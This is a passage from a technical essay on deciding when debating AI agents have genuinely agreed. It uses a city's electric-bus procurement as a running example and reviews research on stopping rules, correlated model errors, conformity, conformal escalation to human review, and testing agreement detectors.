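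Both sets of questions also have answers that a program can match exactly, so the test provides little evidence about debates in prose, where the judge's score would be hard to replace.

#### Agreement or correctness

For the real test, on MMLU, Morandi fitted $f_1$ to the scores from debates whose final answer was correct and $f_0$ to the scores from debates whose final answer was wrong. Morandi concludes that the judge "cannot discriminate" between correct and incorrect consensus. Because the two distributions represented correct and wrong answers rather than agreement and disagreement, this result does not show that the judge failed to detect agreement.

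On MMLU the judge's average score was 0.93 when the final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. The agents evidently agreed in nearly every debate, and the judge detected that agreement. The scores couldn't predict whether the agreed answer was correct, which a measure of agreement shouldn't be expected to do by itself. If the distributions had been fitted to agreement, the program would probably have stopped most of these debates after one round, with about the same accuracy.

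The paper does describe the other calibration, which is for a detector of agreement. Someone collects debates in which the models are known to have agreed and debates in which they are known not to have, then fits one distribution to each group. Morandi estimates that 50 to 100 debates of the relevant kind are enough. The city needs this calibration, but the real test does not use it.

#### Too few mistakes to learn from

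The calibration used 40 questions for each benchmark, separate from the 200 test questions. The paper doesn't say how many of these the agents got wrong, but the number must have been small. If they were as accurate as in the test, they missed two or three on MMLU and about one, if any, on GSM8K. They must have missed at least one on each, because otherwise there would have been no scores to fit $f_0$ to. Each calibration debate produced eight scores, one per round, but scores from the same debate are hardly independent.

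The distribution fitted to wrong answers on GSM8K is narrow, centered around 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A single debate in which the agents stayed split would produce a similar curve. A distribution fitted to so few failures may not describe the next debate.

Small samples can also produce strange curves. For GSM8K, the fitted models were $f_0 = \text{Beta}(13.21, 21.25)$ and $f_1 = \text{Beta}(0.55, 0.10)$. When both parameters of a Beta distribution are below 1, the curve rises at both ends, so $f_1$ treats very low scores as typical of correct answers, too. Putting these parameters into the formula gives absurd results:

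| Judge's score | Evidence under the fitted GSM8K models | Verdict after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | +149 | Consensus |
| 0.10 | +5.9 | Consensus |
| 0.37 | −3.1 | No consensus |
| 0.50 | −2.0 | Continue |
| 1.00 | +267 | Consensus |

If the judge found no agreement at all, the program would stop and report consensus. Low scores are presumably rare on easy maths problems, so this may not have affected the test, but it would matter a lot in a debate where agents often disagree. The figures for scores of 0 and 1 depend on a small adjustment, here one in a million, that keeps the logarithms finite. This adjustment reproduces the paper's value of 266.7 for a perfect score.

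With the MMLU models, the problem is instead that no debate could end before the cap as long as the judge kept reporting high agreement. A perfect score adds only about 0.07 to the total, so eight rounds of perfect agreement bring it to less than 0.6, well short of the 2.94 boundary. The score that counts most strongly against consensus, 0.97, subtracts 0.30, which brings the total to −2.4 after eight rounds. Morandi points out that the calibration reveals this before anyone pays for the debates.

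A builder can easily catch both problems by checking that a higher score always counts as stronger evidence of agreement. With Beta distributions, this is true if $a_1 \ge a_0$ and $b_1 \le b_0$. The simulated models pass this check, but both fitted models fail it. Morandi rejected a more flexible type of curve partly because it could violate this property, but the fitted Beta distributions violate it as well.

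#### When the agents repeat themselves

The other weak point is the assumption that scores are independent from round to round. When Morandi simulated scores that were correlated between rounds, the error rates stayed modest, rising from about 1.5% with no correlation to about 7% with a correlation of 0.6, against a target of 5%.

A stable split is a harder case, because the judge may read the same three answers and give the same score every round. Suppose the judge scores the split over the grid upgrade at 0.60, because the agents agree on the number of buses. With the simulated MMLU models, each round adds 0.89, so after four rounds the total is 3.58 and the program reports consensus. If the judge scored the same split at 0.45, the total after four rounds would be −3.12 and the program would report no consensus. In both cases the program counts one observation four times, since the agents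 say nothing new between rounds.

The simplest fix is to add a score to the total only if at least one agent has changed its claim since the last round or has answered a new question. The deadlock counter can handle repeated answers.

With that change, the sequential test is a reasonable choice for someone who runs hundreds of similar debates, as long as its distributions are fitted to labelled agreement and the judge isn't also one of the agents. The city has only one debate, so it has nothing to calibrate the test on. Comparing the percentages and conditions directly, and repeating the comparison once to confirm the result, is easier to check and probably no worse.

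### Measuring beliefs, evidence and arguments separately

A single score may not show whether two agents differ in their evidence or in their conclusions. They may recommend the same number of buses after reading different documents, or read the same documents and draw different conclusions. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) measure agreement on evidence and agreement on conclusions separately. Their system, MACI, runs a debate between two agents. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer and cites passages that support its view, and a moderator program computes four signals.

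| Signal | How the program measures it | Role in the stopping condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of beliefs | Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' probabilities, from 0 to 1 | Must have stopped falling |
| Overlap of evidence | Passages cited by both agents, divided by all passages cited | None |
| Quality of evidence | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the cited passages and a target for the task | Must be above a threshold |
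| Quality of arguments | A score from 0 to 1 by a judge from a different model family | Indirect: it filters out weak arguments and gives more weight to the stronger agent |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the agents' average belief minus the average of their own entropies. This is the same subtraction that separates disagreement between agents from uncertainty within each agent when a program pools repeated samples. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the agents' probabilities and $m$ is their average, then

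$$D = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p_A) - \tfrac12 H(p_B).$$

Suppose two bus agents are choosing between a conditional and an unconditional commitment. A gives the conditional commitment a probability of 80%, and B gives it 20%. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own entropy is 0.72 bits, so $D$ is 0.28.

MACI doesn't stop when $D$ is low. It stops when $D$ is no longer falling by much relative to what remains. With bars for averages over the last few rounds, the progress ratio is

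$$r_D = \frac{\overline{[D_{t-1}-D_t]_+}}{\overline{D_{t-1}}+0.001},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.38 in one round, the ratio for that round is about 5%. A similar ratio tracks how much the agents' combined uncertainty is shrinking. The debate ends once both ratios have been below their thresholds for a set number of consecutive rounds and the evidence is good enough.

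So MACI can stop while the agents still disagree. If A stays at 80% and B at 20%, neither ratio shows progress, and the debate ends with $D$ still at 0.28. Since the formula counts only falls in disagreement, agents whose beliefs are moving further apart also show no progress. This is fine for deciding when more debate would waste money, but a reader has to check $D$ to see whether the agents agreed. The stopping condition also leaves out the overlap of evidence, although Chang and Chang write in a footnote that they require both shared evidence and shared beliefs.

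When progress stalls, the moderator also lowers a setting for how contentious the agents should be. At 0.9 the agents get instructions to challenge each other aggressively, and at 0.5 to build on the points they agree on. Any later fall in disagreement may partly reflect the new instructions. Du and colleagues' more deferential prompt raised consensus but lowered accuracy, so a late drop in $D$ deserves some suspicion.

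#### Results

Chang and Chang tested MACI on 1,500 medical cases that asked models to name a disease from a list of symptoms, using pairs of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best pair, GPT-4o and Claude, put the right disease first in 78.6% of cases, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o alone. MACI was 3.9 points more accurate than a majority vote and 3.7 points more than a debate in which the agents were equally contentious throughout, and it generated 19% fewer tokens. Its stated confidence was also closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.081 instead of 0.103.

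These results are for the whole system, and its other parts had large effects. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points without the evidence-quality filter, and by 3.9 to 6.0 points when the level of contentiousness was fixed. It is therefore hard to attribute much of the improvement to the stopping condition. In a second test, on 619 news articles, MACI narrowed the gap between bias judgments made from different partisan viewpoints by 68%.

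A judge model produces the quality scores, so Chang and Chang also swapped the judge on 100 cases. The winning answer changed in only 2% to 3% of them, although the judges' agreement beyond chance was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68). For that reason, Chang and Chang use the judge's score only as a weight and as one part of the stopping procedure. They also warn that weaker judges may be less stable.

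MACI is meant for questions with at least 20 possible answers. Chang and Chang think a majority vote is usually enough when there are five or fewer. But MACI's formulas still need a finite list of answers, and each agent has to assign probabilities to them. For the bus question, the officials could write a list that combines several shares of the fleet with the presence or absence of the grid condition. They would then have to trust the probabilities the agents give, and the list would leave out any plan the officials hadn't thought of. MACI's simplest idea, recording what each agent relies on separately from what it recommends, is probably the most useful one for the city.

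### What to return when there is no agreement

Some debates will reach the round cap without agreement, and the program still has to return something. Bijux's *Convergence guarantees (spec)*, written for software that refines its decisions repeatedly, requires the final status to record whether the run converged, how many iterations it took and, where relevant, the reason. This is a better minimum than having another model write a smooth summary of the final answers, which would probably hide the dispute.

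The right response depends on why the debate reached the cap without agreement. If the agents were still changing their claims, another round or two may be enough, but that is not the case if they had settled on different answers. If the program couldn't tell whether they agreed, for instance because the judge's verdicts conflicted, a person should read the answers before anyone runs more rounds.

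Morandi keeps "no consensus" separate from "capped" for a similar reason. The evidence favours disagreement when the total crosses the lower boundary, but is inconclusive when the debate reaches the cap. According to the paper, the program returns the most confident agent's answer when there is no consensus, and the most common answer when the debate is capped.

A fallback like this makes sense for a maths problem, as long as the status stays attached to the answer. It is dangerous for the city's contract, because the city would follow the most common answer and commit to 130 buses without A's warning about the grid. An agent's confidence is no better a guide, since B could be very confident simply because it never considered the grid.

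Morandi also describes a prototype that writes a report when there is no consensus. It identifies the smallest claim in dispute, which agents took which side and how their positions changed, what information would have settled the matter, and whether to pass the question to a stronger model, a person or a larger panel. For the bus debate, suppose that the program asked about the grid in round 3, that B and C stood by their advice, and that nobody changed position in rounds 4 and 5. The procurement officer could then receive this:

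| | Report to the procurement officer |
|---|---|
| Status | Stable split; stopped after round 5 |
| Agreed | Convert about two thirds of the fleet by 2030 |
| In dispute | Whether the commitment should depend on the grid upgrade |
| Positions | A has made its advice conditional since round 1; B and C advise committing either way, and confirmed this when asked in round 3 |
| Missing information | How many buses the depot can charge on its present connection |
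| Next step | Ask the grid operator before signing |

The row on missing information is the most useful one here. Using a stronger model or adding ten more agents wouldn't reveal the capacity of the depot's connection, but the grid operator can look it up. MACI similarly turns the remaining uncertainty into a plan for what to look up next. This suits the medical cases, which list the patient's current symptoms but no test results or medical history. Two agents may disagree about such a case because it doesn't contain enough information to decide.

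The program should write the "agreed" row from the claims it matched, rather than ask a model to describe the common ground. The finance officer can use that row straight away, since she or he needs only the number of buses for the budget, but the procurement officer has to wait for the grid operator.

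## Judging whether the agreement is evidence

Even a perfect detector would report some agreements that provide very little evidence for the agreed answer. Suppose agent A drops its condition in round 3, so that all three agents advise the city to convert two thirds of the fleet whatever happens to the grid. The detector correctly reports that they agree, but the procurement officer still has to decide how much more to trust the advice because three agents gave it.

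That depends on how often the agents agree when they are right and how often they agree when they are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds(right, given agreement)} = \text{odds(right)} \times \frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

If agents agree on 90% of the questions they get right and 30% of those they get wrong, agreement triples the odds that their answer is right. If they agree on 90% of both, agreement is no evidence. Agents can agree on a wrong answer because they influence one another, because they made the same mistake before the debate, or because no agent's output included the fact that would have changed their answers.

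### Influence during the debate

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted how often debates end in wrong consensus, where all the agents give the same incorrect answer. Three agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, independently answered ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, then debated for three more rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 469 of those disagreements (23.9%) ended in wrong consensus. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

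Wang and colleagues attribute this to agents reinforcing one another's views, but their counts don't establish the cause. A model may change its answer simply because someone asks it again.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added the missing control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For each agent on each disputed question, the researchers then ran the next round in three separate ways, always starting from the same first answer. The agent reconsidered alone, or saw the other agents' answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases:

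| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted another agent's answer on seeing the answers | 960 (18%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held firm until it saw the reasoning, then adopted another agent's answer | 487 (9%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
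| Never changed | 1,687 (32%) | – | – | – |
| Some other pattern | 143 (3%) | – | – | – |

Hao and colleagues call the 960 cases strict conformity. The 487 cases they call reasoning-only peer adoption come closest to persuasion. But the largest group of changes needed no influence from other agents, and someone who watched only the debate would have wrongly attributed many of them to that influence.

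Persuasion was no safer than conformity, as agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed agents another agent's wrong answer, with or without a plausible but false argument for it. The test used cases in which GPT-4o was likely to be misled, so the rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce. Adding the argument raised the share of agents adopting the wrong answer from 64% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

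The number of agents behind an answer also had a large effect. The researchers constructed the answers of four other agents, and accuracy was 6% when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. An agent with the only correct answer therefore has little chance of convincing the rest.

This influence did not make the group's final answer more accurate. A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, but the exchange took 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 majority answers and spoiled 107 others. The agents were copies of one older model and had a single round of discussion, so an exchange between different models might help more. How often agents change their answers also varies a great deal by model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash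 changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Telling agents to resist influence did not detectably improve accuracy when Hao and colleagues tried it. They added a prompt encouraging independence in the fifth of cases where agents were most likely to change their answers. The prompt reduced harmful changes, but it seems to have reduced helpful ones too. Their program could predict fairly well which agents would change their answers, but not whether changing would help them.

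### Mistakes the agents already share

Agents can also be wrong together without influencing each other. Condorcet's theorem guarantees reliable majorities only if the voters' mistakes are independent, but language models' mistakes are correlated.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of models on two leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

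| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed. Choosing agents from different companies is therefore not enough to make their errors independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

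Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share mistakes. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and miss questions independently of each other. If they choose wrong options at random, 94% of the answers they agree on will be right. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, that falls to 90%. If they also miss exactly the same questions, rather than missing questions independently, it falls to 80%.

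Random choice is a generous baseline, because people who write exams try to make some wrong options tempting. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each letter. On a small set of questions from GPQA, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models still shared more wrong answers than expected:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected |
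|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

With so few questions, the difference for Opus could be chance. Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. On one question, for example, the key lists B but all four models chose D.

#### Measuring how alike two models are

A builder choosing agents for a debate would want to know which models make different mistakes. Counting how often their answers match doesn't show this, because two accurate models match mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for accuracy. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed rate of agreement, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the models' accuracies, and $k$ the number of options. Then

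$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}.$$

Two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options instead of single choices.)

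Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

A judge model's confirmation is also limited evidence that the agents are right, because the judge may make the same mistakes they do. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-form answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

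Goel and colleagues define the measure for multiple-choice questions and extend it to classification and to answers that a program can match exactly, but leave a version for prose to future work. That version mainly needs a program that checks whether two claims are equivalent. A builder could ask each candidate model a few hundred short questions with known answers, then count how often two models' wrong answers make the same claim.

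### Facts that nobody mentions

Agents can reason well and still agree on the wrong answer if the decisive fact stays in one agent's prompt. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. All group members have the facts that favour the worse option, but the facts that favour the better one are divided among them. The group can find the better option only if members share what they alone know. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) gives biased sharing of information as one reason human groups often do no better than individuals.

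The largest recent test with language models is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, then voted. Each of the company's models went through 400 episodes. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

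Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, if a 2-2 tie counts as a failure. Most of the tested models therefore did no better than random voting, or only slightly better, and some did clearly worse. Some of their failures may have been ties instead of agreements on the wrong option. The score for Mythos 5 suggests that stronger models are much better at agreeing on the right option, though even they did somewhat worse when the facts were split up.

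The bus debate would become a hidden-profile task if the city gave each agent a different file. Suppose only A has the letter in which the grid operator says the depot can charge 60 buses on its current connection. If A writes "provided the grid connection is upgraded" without mentioning the letter, B and C have no reason to treat the condition as more than caution. If A then drops the condition, all three agree on a plan that A had the evidence to reject.

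The best remedy is to share the facts before asking for opinions. Each agent first lists the relevant facts from its file, without making a recommendation. The program then gives the combined list to all the agents. If everything fits in one prompt, the city may not need separate files, since a single agent with all the facts did so well in Anthropic's test.

### How much agreement raises the odds

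Agreement is still evidence, and in some conditions it is quite good evidence. Ding measured its value with 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. They had three versions of GPT-4.1 answer each question 50 times, and recorded how many of the 50 answers matched the most common one. The study mostly measures how well a model agrees with itself, so it covers shared mistakes but not influence or missing facts.

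Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy in every test, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that ranking the questions by agreement also ranked them by accuracy. The table compares accuracy on all the GPQA questions with accuracy on those where at least 80% of a model's answers matched. The last column is the ratio from Bayes' rule.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy at 80% agreement or more | Odds multiplied by |
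|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |

The Claude rows come from a smaller check with 48 questions and 10 answers each. In both families, agreement was less informative for the largest model than for the mid-sized one. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and Opus 4.7 on 88%. When a model's answers agree this often, agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

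The same thing happens at the end of a debate. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 97% of debates ended in unanimity, and 85% of the unanimous answers were right. The group was right on 83% to 86% of all questions, depending on the results for the few that didn't end in unanimity. Final unanimity therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by at most 1.24. This is also why a judge's agreement score couldn't predict which MMLU answers were correct in Morandi's test.

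Agreement before the debate was much stronger evidence. The published counts imply that when the three agents gave the same answer before reading one another's, about 95% of their final unanimous answers were right. When they disagreed at first and later became unanimous, about 75% were. Unanimity from the start roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer. This is partly because agents agree immediately on easy questions, but the signal is just as useful for deciding whether to check an answer.

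Agreement can also show when more computation would be wasted. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling a model once its answers agree. The rule needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. Stopping requires only that more answers wouldn't change the result, which can be true even when the result is wrong.

### When to act and when to ask a person

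A program that can't tell whether an agreed answer is right can still decide which answers a person should check. Wang and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a method that uses questions with known answers to set a threshold. Their program

1. asks every agent for a probability for each option,
2. averages these, so that each option $y$ has a pooled probability $P(y)$,
3. does the same for $n$ labelled questions and records $s_i = 1 - P(\text{correct option})$ for each, so that a high score means the agents gave the right option little probability,
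4. sorts these scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate,
5. keeps every option of the new question with $P(y) \ge 1-\hat q$,
6. acts if exactly one option is left, and otherwise sends the question to a person.

With 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.90, an option needs a pooled probability of at least 10% to be kept. The program acts on a split of 93% and 7%, but it sends a split of 85% and 15% to a person, even if every agent prefers the same option.

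If the new question comes from the same kind of source as the labelled ones, the surviving options include the correct one at least 95% of the time. This is an average over all questions, so it doesn't guarantee that 95% of the answers the program acts on are right, or that the method works equally well in every subject.

#### How well it caught wrong consensus

The debates ended in wrong consensus 586 times and in correct consensus 3,434 times, including questions on which the agents had agreed from the start. Wang and colleagues compared the conformal method with simpler rules based on the probability of the top option or the entropy of the pooled probabilities.

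| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal method, 5% error rate | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Flag if the top option is below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Same, with a threshold tuned on labelled questions | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy, with a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The conformal method flagged about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones, so roughly 70% of the answers a reviewer checked would need no correction. About 96% of the unanimous answers it didn't flag were right. A fixed threshold of 95% did nearly as well and required no labelled questions. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist of options it gives the reviewer.

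The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The method was very useful in physics, where it flagged 71% of wrong agreements and only 8% of correct ones. In law, it flagged 98% of wrong agreements and 96% of correct ones. The agents were so often confidently wrong about law that an option could survive with a pooled probability of 0.3%, and nearly seven of the ten options survived on average. A lawyer using the system would have to check almost every answer, with little indication of which were doubtful.

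#### Stopping as soon as one option is left

The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a program that stops as soon as only one option survives, because the risk of a mistake again adds up from round to round. With an error rate of 5% in each of four rounds, the total risk could reach 20%.

One conservative fix is to allow an error rate of 1.25% per round, which keeps the total at or below 5% whenever the program stops. More options would then remain, and more questions would go to a person. Wang and colleagues tested stopping as soon as only one option remained. Of the answers settled before the last round, 90% to 97% were right, depending on the subject. This accuracy was measured on their questions and is not guaranteed.

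#### What prose would need

Like MACI, the method needs a finite list of options, because it averages the agents' probabilities for each one. Someone must also be able to mark one option as correct for each labelled question. In a prose debate, the program would have to build the list itself.

The program could collect the claims in the agents' first answers, merge those that are equivalent under the written rule, and add an entry for "something else". The agents would then give each entry a probability. Merging mistakes would affect the decision. If two wordings of one claim stay separate, a pooled probability of 96% might be split into two of 48%, and the program would request an unnecessary review. If the program merges a conditional and an unconditional commitment, it could find one option at 96% and act while the agents still disagree about the grid.

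The list of candidates can also omit the right answer. Suppose it does so on 10% of the labelled questions, and each of these gets the worst possible score, 1. If the allowed error rate is 5%, the threshold also becomes 1, so no option is ruled out and every question goes to a person. That is safe but useless, and only a better list can fix it. A bus plan may have no right answer to label. The city could use experts' recommendations instead, but the guarantee would then cover only agreement with those experts.

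### Keeping a record of how the agents agreed

For a single debate in prose, without labelled examples, the most useful thing the city can do is record how the agents reached agreement. The record starts with their independent first answers, because the program can't recover them later. A final agreement deserves more trust if the agents agreed from the start than if they began with three different plans.

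The program should also log every change of claim, with the round, the old and new claims, and the argument the agent gave for changing. It should log claims instead of whole texts, since agents' wording can become more similar while they still disagree. An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, so important changes are worth testing as Hao and colleagues did, by repeating the agent's turn first without the other agents' answers, then with their answers but not their arguments. If the agent changes its claim without seeing the other answers, the others didn't persuade it. If it changes only once it sees their answers, it is probably following the majority. This takes two extra calls for each change, and repeating them a few times would help rule out random variation.

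Researchers have tried to summarise such records in a few numbers. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score each agent's stance in every round from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and have a judge model rate the quality of its reasoning from 0 to 1. Engagement is the average change of stance, weighted by the quality of the reasoning. With $x_a^t$ for agent $a$'s stance in round $t$, $q_a^t$ for the quality rating, and $A$ agents over $T$ rounds,

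$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}|.$$

Responsiveness measures whether agents move towards the average stance of the others. Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents attract the others equally, and 1 if a single agent attracts them all. Balance falls if the disagreement disappears in a single round or repeatedly shrinks and grows. If $C_{\text{total}}$ is the total fall in the spread of stances, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in one round and $V$ the number of reversals, then

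$$\text{Balance} = \left(1-\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1-\frac{V}{T-2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Pitre and colleagues report that these measures matched people's preferences between debates better than consensus or a judge's overall score did. On questions with known answers, debates that scored better also reached the right answer more often. But the formulas can't always distinguish a model that changed its stance for a good reason from one that gave in. Suppose the models are debating whether to commit to the buses without waiting for the grid upgrade. A's stance starts at −2, and B's and C's start at 1. In the next round A moves to 1, and nobody moves after that.

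| | A writes "I agree with the others" (quality 0.2) | A cites a new letter confirming the upgrade (quality 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement over three rounds | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Influence asymmetry | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Balance | 0 | 0 |

Engagement is the only score that differs between the two cases, and it differs only because the judge rated the two reasons differently. Balance is zero in both, although a new letter is an excellent reason for a disagreement to end in one round. A debate in which nobody changes position would get a perfect balance of 1. These scores are better for choosing which transcripts a person should read than for approving an agreement.

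If A drops its condition in round 3, the program can repeat A's turn to find out why. Suppose A keeps the condition when it reconsiders alone, but drops it when it sees only that B and C recommend an unconditional commitment. The procurement officer should then receive the agreement with a note that A withdrew its warning about the grid without any new information. The officer still needs the grid operator's answer, even though all three recommendations now match.

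## Testing a detector before relying on it

A stopping rule can't be more reliable than the detector it depends on, but designers of stopping rules often assume the detector works. Morandi, for example, writes that the sequential test should "assume a working consensus judge". The city can first test its own detector on debates about similar questions, such as whether to electrify the refuse lorries or replace the harbour ferries.

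### Labelling real debates

Suppose the city runs 60 of these debates for five rounds each, with the agents and prompts it plans to use. Two people read the answers from all 300 rounds and label each round settled, unsettled or unclear under the contract rule. They work separately and don't see the detector's output. Afterwards they discuss the rounds they labeled differently and set aside any they can't resolve.

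The two annotators' agreement before they discuss their labels is the benchmark for the detector. If they agree on 90% of rounds, a detector that matches each of them about 90% of the time probably does as well as a third person would. They should also report a figure corrected for chance agreement. If each marks 20% of rounds as settled, 90% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.69.

The labellers should compare the agents' claims and ignore how agreeable the agents sound. For *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025), crowd workers labelled exchanges between human speakers and often marked "mm-hm" and "yeah" as agreement. Adding a second batch of their raw labels made the paper's classifier worse, so the researchers checked the ambiguous cases by hand.

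Language models can sound agreeable for reasons mostly unrelated to their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had agents debate 50 opinion questions and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. In debates between two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, agents reported strong agreement with the other agent's message in 92% of friendly replies and 17% of hostile ones. But in every set-up Qian tested, the agents' final choice of answer matched their first in over 90% of comparisons. A detector that looks for expressions of agreement would mostly measure the tone the agents were told to use.

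Collecting more answers can't replace labels. McCabe and colleagues used 100 answers as their benchmark because semantic entropy has no ground truth, but a comparison method that treats 65% and 15% as the same claim would probably make that mistake however many answers it compared.

### Is there a public set to use instead?

A search limited to arXiv found no public set of debates between different models in which people had labelled every round for agreement in meaning. One may exist elsewhere, perhaps in a code repository. The closest matches each lack something the city needs.

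Qian used a judge model to label agreement in open-ended debates. One of the study's authors checked 50 of the labels and accepted 43. Each label compares a reply with the message it answers, so none covers the whole group. In their study of failed debates, Pitre and colleagues used a language model to label the round in which a premature consensus began, covering 304 debates. Two labelling runs agreed on whether there was a premature consensus in 81% of debates (kappa 0.62). When both runs found one, they put its start in the same round 81% of the time.

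*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tracks agreement round by round, but it uses logic puzzles in which agents assign a role to each player, so a program can detect agreement by exact match. *Argument Collapse* (2026) provides labels for how far the arguments in pairs of essays overlap, which could help test a claim-by-claim comparison, though the essays don't form a debate. The model that labelled the essays' stances matched one author on only 70% of a sample of 20.

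Researchers who lack a suitable set sometimes test a detector on a related task. Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Finding Common Ground*, 2025) built a judge that ends a simulated meeting once the participants agree. They tested six models for this role on stance detection, which asks whether a text is for or against a topic. The best model, Llama 3 70B, got 93% right on one dataset and 67% on another. Only two of the second dataset's 675 examples were neutral, so it hardly tested answers like agent C's, which opens with neither "yes" nor "no".

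Heller and colleagues also had a language model rate the judge's verdicts in a simulated conference on drug policy. They conclude that models can reliably detect agreement, but their stance results don't establish this. Two agents who favour battery buses have the same stance even if one wants to convert 10% of the fleet and the other 90%. Heller and colleagues recognise the risk of ending a debate without real agreement, but stance accuracy can't measure how often that happens.

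Published detectors are also hard to compare without a shared set. Researchers have tested them on different questions and usually with different definitions of agreement, so the city can't pick one from a ranking.

### Pairs with known answers

Real debates may contain few examples of a particular mistake, so the city can test for it directly by taking a claim, changing one thing, and writing down what the verdict should be. The original claim in this table is "The city should convert 65% of the fleet by 2030".

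| Change | Altered claim | Budget rule | Contract rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "By 2030, 65% of the city's buses should be converted" | Same | Same |
| Negation | "The city should not convert 65% of the fleet by 2030" | Different | Different |
| Small change of number | "The city should convert 67% of the fleet by 2030" | Same | Same |
| Large change of number | "The city should convert 15% of the fleet by 2030" | Different | Different |
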